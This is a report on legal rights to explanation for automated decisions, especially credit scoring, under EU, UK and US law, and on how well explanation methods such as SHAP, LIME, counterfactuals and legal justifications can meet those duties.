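The organization has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. The person must be able to understand which of their data the organization used. This duty applies even when the model is complicated. Just handing over a complex formula, or describing every step in detail, does not fulfil it, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. Since the objection is to formulas that people can't follow, a lender that uses a short scorecard might well comply by sending the applicant the scorecard with their points filled in.

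For scoring, the Court said that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result. This closely resembles a counterfactual explanation. The Court did not say how many changes to report or how to choose them, so it did not address the problem of a provider that picks harmless ones.

The Austrian court had also asked whether CK must be able to verify the explanation. The Court of Justice did not expressly grant a right to do so. It is unlawful to explain something other than the procedure actually applied, and Dun & Bradstreet had to explain why the real result differed from the one it sent CK. But a person who receives a plausible false explanation may see no reason to complain.

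### Who may see a trade secret?

Under Recital 63 of the GDPR, trade secrets are protected but should not lead to a refusal of all information. Austrian law generally denied access when it would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR rules out such a provision, because authorities and courts have to weigh the interests on both sides in each case.

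A company that considers part of an explanation secret must now give that part to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much of it, if any, the applicant may see. The same procedure applies if the explanation contains other people's personal data, as the expert's list of scores would have. SCHUFA decided for itself to withhold the facts and weights from OQ, which would not satisfy this rule.

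### Two newer rights in the EU

The GDPR right to information about the logic of a decision is strongest when no person takes a real part in making it. Two newer EU laws also cover decisions in which people take part.

Article 18(8) of Consumer Credit Directive 2023/2225 gives consumers the right to request an explanation of a creditworthiness assessment if the lender used automated processing of their personal data to help make it. They have this right even if the processing didn't determine the result and the lender approved the loan. The explanation must be clear and comprehensible, and include the logic and risks of the processing and its significance for the decision. Consumers can also give their point of view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. The directive generally covers consumer loans of up to €100,000 but not mortgages. Member states had to apply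 national laws implementing it from November 20, 2026.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers more kinds of decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). It applies when an organization bases a decision on output from a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III, such as one that evaluates creditworthiness, screens job applicants or assesses claims for public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right does not cover safety components in critical infrastructure, such as road traffic or the supply of water and electricity (Steptoe, *EU AI Act Decoded*).

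Unlike the other two laws, this one lets the person obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. If a recruiter rejects an applicant after reading a language model's assessment, the employer has to explain how the assessment affected the decision and what else mattered. The text does not expressly require the employer to explain how the model reached its assessment. Under a recital reproduced by Springlex (2024), the explanation should also give people a basis for exercising their rights, which could justify asking for more.

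Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. A borrower refused by a program without human involvement would therefore rely on the GDPR, while the job applicant might need Article 86. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumer organization BEUC, argues that the Court's interpretation of "meaningful" in the Dun & Bradstreet case should also apply to Article 86, which uses the same word. BEUC also wants explanations to reveal possible breaches of the AI Act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight. Article 86 does not mention such information, and BEUC is asking for official guidelines that include it.

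### Did the Digital Omnibus postpone Article 86?

In 2026, the EU amended the AI Act shortly before most of it was due to apply. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Parliament and the Council adopted the changes in June, and they appeared in the EU's Official Journal on July 24. In its version of the text, the Council of the European Union (2026) says the high-risk duties were delayed because the technical standards and the national authorities that would supervise the rules were late.

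The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the rules for high-risk systems. For systems listed in Annex III, these sections will apply from December 2, 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the Omnibus neither amends it nor gives it a new date, so it applies from August 2, 2026, the Act's general date of application.

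The right may still have little effect before December 2027. The postponed sections include Article 6, which classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk, and the amended text doesn't settle whether Article 86 can be invoked before Article 6 applies. A lender could argue that it can't, because no system is legally high-risk until then. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that lawmakers could have postponed the right explicitly if they had wanted to.

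A transitional rule could limit the right for longer. Under the amended Article 111, if a high-risk system was already in service before the high-risk rules take effect, the Act applies to organizations using it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this limit also covers Article 86. A lender that keeps using a scoring system from 2025 without redesigning it might never owe an explanation under the AI Act, although it could still owe one under the GDPR or the Consumer Credit Directive. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not they are redesigned.

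### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22. The new Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026, permit most significant automated decisions as long as the organization provides safeguards. Stricter conditions still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. A decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved. When organizations assess whether a person was meaningfully involved, they must consider how far the decision relies on profiling.

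Article 22C provides safeguards similar to the European ones, allowing people to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. The organization must also give them "information about" the decision, but the article doesn't specify how detailed it must be. The government can add requirements by regulation under Article 22D. UK law also retains the right to meaningful information about the logic involved. British courts may consider the Dun & Bradstreet judgment when interpreting this right, but they don't have to follow it.

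### Reasons for credit refusals in the United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR, but since the 1970s its credit law has required lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, the lender must either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can request them. It normally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to do so. The duty is the same whether a person or a program made the decision.

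Lenders must give the principal reasons for their decision. They can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score or didn't meet their internal standards. The official commentary on Regulation B says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. Lenders don't have to explain how or why a fact counted against the applicant, but they must name the facts that the system actually scored, even if the applicant can't see what those facts have to do with repaying a loan.

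The commentary also describes ways to select the reasons. One is to compare the applicant's points for each fact with the average among people who just passed. The applicant in the earlier scorecard example lost two points for high debts and got none for time in their job. Suppose people who just passed lost 0.6 points for debts on average and gained 0.6 for time in their job. The applicant is 1.4 points below them on debts, 0.6 below on time in their job, and above them on everything else, so the lender would report high debts and short employment, in that order. For a scorecard, these differences equal the SHAP scores computed with people who just passed as the comparison population.

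The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In 2022, it said that lenders must give reasons even when their model is too complex to understand. In 2023, it warned them against choosing the closest reason on a standard checklist. For example, if an algorithm refused someone credit because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason. The Bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, but the statute and Regulation B continued to require specific reasons.

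### California and Colorado

Some American states have added rules that go beyond credit. California's privacy regulator adopted rules for technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in areas such as employment, housing, education, healthcare and lending. Businesses that already use such technology have until January 1, 2027 to comply. A person can then ask for information about the technology's purpose, its logic and the outcome. The information about the logic must let them understand how the technology processed their data to produce an output about them.

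These requirements are close to those of the Court of Justice, except that a Californian business may leave trade secrets out of its answer without first submitting them to an authority. California's privacy statute exempts personal information covered by federal financial privacy law, so many bank customers will have to rely on Regulation B instead.

Colorado's first such law, SB 24-205 of 2024, combined elements of the American and European approaches. An organization that made an unfavorable decision about matters such as a job or a loan would have had to tell the person the principal reasons, how and how much an AI system contributed, and the type and source of the data. The law would also have let people correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. The legislature delayed the law in 2025 and returned to the subject in 2026 with SB 26-189, so the 2024 wording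 is not a reliable guide to current duties.

### What each law asks for

None of these laws requires a complete account of the model, and the Court of Justice considers a detailed description of every step inadequate. Rao's regulatory theorem is about explanations of whole models that are both readable and nearly error-free, so it does not show that any of these duties is impossible to fulfil.

| Law | Applies from | What triggers the right | What the person can obtain |
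|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | May 2018 | A significant decision based solely on automated processing, including a score on which a lender draws strongly | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | November 20, 2026, through national law | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | An explanation of the assessment, including the logic, risks and effects of the processing |
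| AI Act, Article 86 | August 2, 2026, but possibly with little effect before December 2027 | A significant decision based on the output of a listed high-risk AI system | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | February 2026 | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | 1970s | A refusal of credit or similar adverse action, automated or not | The specific principal reasons |
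| California's rules on automated decisions | January 1, 2027 for existing uses | A significant decision in which technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment | The purpose, logic and outcome, except for trade secrets |

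## Can available methods give what the law requires?

None of these laws specifies an explanation method, so a lender has to work out what an applicant needs to know. That depends on what the applicant should be able to do with the information.

### What the right is for

Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, bases the right on informed self-advocacy, people's ability to argue their own case to an institution and adapt to its rules. Opacity threatens this ability most in hierarchical institutions that people can't easily leave. Vredenburgh argues that an institution owes people both a causal explanation of how a rule led to the decision and a normative explanation of why it has that rule.

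An explanation can tell an applicant what to change without showing whether the decision was fair. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (Taylor, 2023) gives the example of a bank that refuses a mortgage because the applicant has no long record of repaying loans. That reason is enough for an applicant who wants to know what to change, but someone judging whether the bank is fair also needs to know why the record counts. The record might indicate that a person uses credit responsibly, or it might merely correlate with wealth, in which case relying on it could entrench inequality. No analysis of the model alone can settle this, because the model may use the record in exactly the same way in both cases.

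| What someone wants to do | What they need to know |
|---|---|
| Get a different decision next time | A change that they can make and that will still work later |
| Have a wrong decision reversed | The data on file, and evidence that the decision was wrong |
| Judge whether a rule is fair | Why each fact counts, and how the rule treats other people |
| Assess harm to society | The results for everyone affected |

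Giving reasons also affects the people who give them. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, identify four functions of reasons in law: making officials decide more carefully, helping people appeal, respecting both sides as rational agents, and strengthening the authority of whoever decides. They argue that machine explanations perform only the last function well. A model doesn't become more careful because another program will explain its output, but people comply more readily with a computer's request when it includes a justification, even an empty one. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues conclude that a right to explanation could sometimes do applicants more harm than good.

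Their argument about care leaves out the people who choose the model, although they concede a possible effect on designers. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) reports that banks tend to choose simpler models that are accurate enough, and that legislation is one of the main reasons organizations adopt internal rules on explanation. A duty to give reasons may therefore influence which model a bank builds.

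Taylor doubts that there is a right to explanation, because the facts that made a difference to a decision may be impossible to extract from an opaque system, a program has no reasons of its own, and the required disclosure would go far beyond what anyone demanded of bank managers. Taylor would instead judge automated systems by their outcomes, for example by whether they consistently favor the rich. In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) also find that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

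The first objection is weak for lending, because a lender can change a fact and run the model again. The lender can also give reasons, by saying why it records loan history and what it trained the model to predict. The drawbacks of disclosure are a more serious problem. But judging only outcomes also has a drawback, which Huang and Grote describe as taking individuals' agency out of the equation. An audit might find that a bank treats all groups equally and still do nothing for a borrower whose income the bank recorded incorrectly.

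### An error somewhere nearby

That borrower needs evidence that the decision was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish two kinds of correct decision. A normatively correct decision matches the fact the lender cares about, which means approving people who will repay and refusing people who won't. The lender can't know in advance who will repay, so it accepts some risk, for instance by approving everyone whose chance of repaying is above 50 percent. An epistemically correct decision applies that policy to the true chance of repayment among people who share the applicant's facts. If 80 percent of them repay, approving them all is epistemically correct, but normatively wrong for the 20 percent who default.

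The lender doesn't know the true chance either, only a model's estimate of it. Applicants may still have sound intuitions, for example, that two nearly identical people should get the same decision. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, if an explanation conflicts with a sound intuition, the model is wrong about the applicant or someone similar. In some of their examples, the decision about the applicant is correct.

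In these examples, a single number between 0 and 1 describes each applicant and equals their true chance of repaying. The lender should approve everyone above 0.5. Its model gives applicants below 0.5 a score of twice their number, and everyone else a score of twice the distance from their number to 1. Approving scores above 0.5 therefore means approving applicants between 0.25 and 0.75.

An applicant at 0.2 has a 20 percent chance of repaying. The model estimates 40 percent, and the lender correctly refuses the loan. A counterfactual then shows the applicant that someone just above 0.25, where the model's estimate passes 50 percent, would get the loan. The applicant objects that such similar people should get the same decision. This is true, but the lender should refuse both. An applicant at 0.76 would have a similar complaint on learning that the model approves someone at 0.74. This time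 the refusal is the mistake, because 76 percent of such applicants repay. The counterfactual shows that the model treats two similar people differently, but not which of them it treats wrongly.

LIME and anchors have the same limitation. For an applicant at 0.6, LIME correctly shows that the model's estimate falls as the number rises, although the true chance increases. The model estimates 80 percent when the true chance is 60, but it is right to approve the applicant, and it also decides correctly for everyone else within 0.1. For an applicant at 0.55, an anchor shows that the model approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75. This reveals that the model wrongly approves people at 0.49, but the applicant's own approval is correct.

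Freiesleben and colleagues also found a conflict in German credit data. A decision tree refused someone who asked for 1,344 Deutschmarks but would have approved a request for 1,382. Few people would think asking for more money makes a borrower safer. The tree was right in 68 percent of test cases, which is worse than approving everyone, since 70 percent of the people in the data were good risks. An explanation like this gives a lender good reason to distrust its model, but it doesn't prove that this applicant would have repaid.

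### Evidence that could reverse a decision

A decision can go wrong because the model's estimate is wrong, the data are wrong, or the lender left out something important. Freiesleben and colleagues propose a kind of evidence for each of these problems.

Conflicting predictions from equally good models are evidence of how reliable the estimate is. Suppose a lender trains 100 versions of its model by the same procedure, and 30 would approve an applicant whom the other 70 would refuse. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 versions are wrong, so a version picked at random has at least a 30 percent chance of being wrong about this applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to report this figure, using versions sampled at random and without regard to the applicant's facts.

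The figure describes the procedure for choosing a model and doesn't give the probability that a particular refusal is wrong. A refusal can be correct no matter how many other versions of the model would have approved the applicant. Disagreement among the versions is better evidence that the outcome depended on an arbitrary choice than that the refusal was wrong. Since all the versions learned from the same data, their agreement doesn't prove that a refusal is right either.

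Applicants have a more direct argument when the data are wrong. If an applicant can prove that an entry is wrong, and the model approves the application with the correct entry, the lender can defend the refusal only by questioning its own model. Explanations are an inefficient way to find such errors. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has recorded too high a ratio of debt to income. A counterfactual would help her find the error only if it happened to include that ratio. Showing her the data on file would take less work and would let her check every entry.

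The third kind of evidence is a fact that the lender never considered. A student accused of cheating can produce earlier drafts and handwritten notes, and a professor would take them into account, but a model with a fixed list of inputs can't. In a medical example from Huang and Grote, a model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and a counterfactual shows that his diet made the difference. Vegan diets often contain little iron, but Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause excess iron. The counterfactual helps him by showing him which assumption to challenge, but only if he knows enough medicine to see the connection.

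Freiesleben and colleagues argue that using additional facts never leads an ideal model to make more normatively wrong decisions. Their proof works if the lender approves everyone with more than a 50 percent chance of repaying, but not for every other threshold. Suppose a lender requires more than 80 percent, and 170 of 200 applicants with the same recorded facts would repay. It approves them all and is wrong about 30. A further fact then divides them into two groups of 100, in which 95 and 75 would repay. The lender now refuses the second group and is wrong about 80 people, 5 it approves and 75 it refuses. The extra fact still helps if a wrong approval counts as four times as bad as a wrong refusal, as an 80 percent threshold implies, because the weighted total of errors falls from 120 to 95. Lenders therefore have a reason to consider new facts, but applicants as a group may not always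 benefit.

According to Freiesleben and colleagues, the GDPR arguably gives people a right to all of this evidence. The case is strongest for the data on file, because people must be able to understand which of their data the organization used. The right to express one's point of view supports letting people submit further facts. Freiesleben and colleagues also want people to be able to test a limited number of alternative inputs on the model. The Court of Justice said that reporting how different inputs would change a credit score could be enough to explain it, but did not say that people can choose those inputs. The argument for disclosing conflicting models is the weakest, because it rests on a recital about minimizing errors that does not mention other models.

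Under Huang and Grote's lower standard, which requires only enough evidence to trigger a review, the refused applicant at 0.2 might deserve one, even though the review should confirm the refusal. Huang and Grote also propose letting people test their own counterfactuals, which would prevent the lender from choosing harmless ones. The lender would have to limit the number of queries, because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information. People may also not know what to ask. Kyle Behm, the subject of a discrimination lawsuit over personality tests used to screen job applicants, knew he had bipolar disorder but might not have realized that it was relevant to the test. Huang and Grote therefore suggest case workers who know the law and the model, though they acknowledge that this would be expensive.

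### Scoring explanation methods against the law

Laws other than the GDPR set different requirements for explanations. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, derived requirements from data protection law, the duties of company managers and others who act on someone's behalf, and product safety and liability law, and found that each field needs explanations with different properties. Existing methods did not fully satisfy any of them. The main shortcomings were in correctness and in estimates of how confident one can be in an explanation.

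Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to measure how well available methods meet the law's requirements. They rated ten widely cited methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and the researchers revised every one after reviewing the literature. For Article 86 of the AI Act, they decided that an explanation must name the facts that influenced the output and no others, stay stable under small changes, and be short. Resistance to manipulation counts half as much as stability. The overall score is the average of three categories.

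| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP (rules learned with the help of SHAP) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE (counterfactuals) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Sovrano and colleagues say that the scores don't prove compliance and are meaningful only when compared with each other. The scores start at 0.2 rather than 0 because the lowest rating, 1, counts as one fifth.

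SHAP ranks first because it has the top rating for naming all the relevant facts and no irrelevant ones. That rating is hard to reconcile with Marques-Silva and Huang's college example, in which SHAP gave the only relevant fact a score of zero. If both faithfulness ratings fell from 5 to 3, SHAP's overall score would be 0.67, slightly below that of anchors. Sovrano and colleagues found that moderate changes to the legal weights leave their rankings unchanged, but that check doesn't test the ratings.

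Article 86 also requires an account of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure. None of the ten methods can provide this, because they examine only the model. Someone at the bank has to say whether an employee looked at the score and what else they considered.

### Should lenders justify decisions instead?

Górski argues that technical explanations are the wrong kind of answer for consumers. Philosophers distinguish how someone reaches a conclusion (the context of discovery) from the reasons that support it (the context of justification). Nobody expects a judge to report which neurons fired, but Górski thinks many explanation tools offer something similar. A judge can't justify a ruling merely by saying that an expert decided, and Górski thinks a bank shouldn't be able to justify a decision merely by citing a credit score.

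A justification would set out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, then argue from them to the decision. In the scorecard example, the lender might tell the applicant that it has to check whether borrowers can afford a loan, that debts above half of yearly income leave little room for repayments, and that the applicant's records show debts above that level. The applicant would then know why debt counts, which neither a SHAP score nor a counterfactual explains.

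As evidence, Górski cites studies in which lawyers were unsure what to make of texts with highlights on the passages that had most influenced a model's classification. Tax lawyers found technical explanations completely unlike anything they normally worked with. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for models that classify cases at the European Court of Human Rights. These findings are a good reason not to send lawyers highlighted text. They are weaker evidence about borrowers, who may find a legal argument as unfamiliar as a list of scores.

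*An Uninterpretable Right* calls explanation rights a misleading response to a deep mismatch between legal and machine reasoning. But the mismatch varies with the model. A rule list or scorecard looks much like the eligibility rules that officials have long applied.

The main danger of a justification is that it can be a rationalization. An appeal court can assess a judge's stated reasons on their merits, even if something else led the judge to the decision. But a loan applicant may act on the stated reason, and pay off debts when the refusal was actually due to a short employment record. The Court of Justice also requires an account of the procedure actually applied. A lender should therefore test the model to establish which facts affected the decision, and only then explain why they matter.

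Górski suggests that language models could write the justifications. Because the models might invent facts, Górski proposes logical rules written by experts as a safeguard. Even with these rules, the models could produce fluent text that makes every refusal sound reasonable, which Wasserman Rozen and colleagues warn about.

### What courts have accepted

Before the Court of Justice ruled on Dun & Bradstreet in 2025, people who went to court often received only general information. Górski, drawing on a 2024 survey of case law by Ljubisa Metikos and Jef Ausloos, describes cases in which people asked for source code, algorithms or the formula behind a credit score. Courts weighed these requests against the companies' economic interests and generally concluded that people didn't need enough information to recalculate their own score. In practice, companies only had to disclose the categories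 of data, the main factors, the purpose of the model and the role of automation.

An appeal court in Amsterdam and the Austrian Federal Administrative Court accepted general weights, which measure how important each factor is across all cases. Such weights can mislead an individual. In Górski's example, income has a general weight of 50 percent, but credit history decides one applicant's case. If that applicant saw only the general weights, they would try to earn more. Since the 2025 ruling, organizations have had to explain how they used the person's own data, so general weights alone should no longer be enough under the GDPR.

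According to Górski, Berlin's data protection authority was the first to require a justification for automated decisions. The American case *Loomis* (2016) shows how a justification can take the place of an explanation. The Wisconsin courts accepted that the workings of COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending, could stay secret because the decision had a separate rationale. The defendant learned why the court had imposed the sentence but could not check the score.

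### Which duties can organizations meet?

| Duty or aim | Can an organization meet it? | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Show which personal data the model used | Yes, with any model | A copy of the entries |
| Describe the AI system's role | Yes, with any model | An account of the whole procedure |
| Let the person comment and obtain a review | Yes, with any model | Staff who can change the decision |
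| Say how different data would have changed the result | Yes, for selected changes | Running the model again |
| Give the principal reasons or main elements | Depends on the model | A readable rule, or an agreed definition of "principal" |
| Explain concisely the procedure actually applied | Depends on the model | A readable rule, or a proven reason for this decision |
| Let the recipient verify the explanation | Not with a post-hoc explanation alone | Access to the model, or a cryptographic proof |
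| Establish that the decision was right | Not with any explanation of the model | Evidence about the person |

The first four duties don't require anyone to understand the model's inner workings, but they still take effort. Testers may need to run a language model thousands of times to detect a small effect, and human review adds nothing if the reviewer always accepts the score.

The choice of model matters most for the next two requirements. The lender with the scorecard can read the principal reasons off the applicant's points. A lender with a large neural network may get a different top four reasons from each method of ranking them, and running the model again doesn't show which facts were the principal ones. A regulator could settle this by defining "principal", but the reasons that fit the definition might still not be the ones that help the applicant most.

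Even a lender using a complex model can sometimes prove that a short reason was sufficient for a particular refusal. If every sufficient reason is long, the lender has to decide what to leave out, and the Court of Justice has given little guidance on how to choose.

No law in the previous section expressly guarantees applicants the last two items in the table, but the right to contest a decision is of little use without them. An authority that can run the model can check whether an explanation is true. Running the model can't settle whether a refused applicant would have repaid, because that is a question about the applicant, and the best evidence may be something the lender never asked for, such as a signed contract for a new job.
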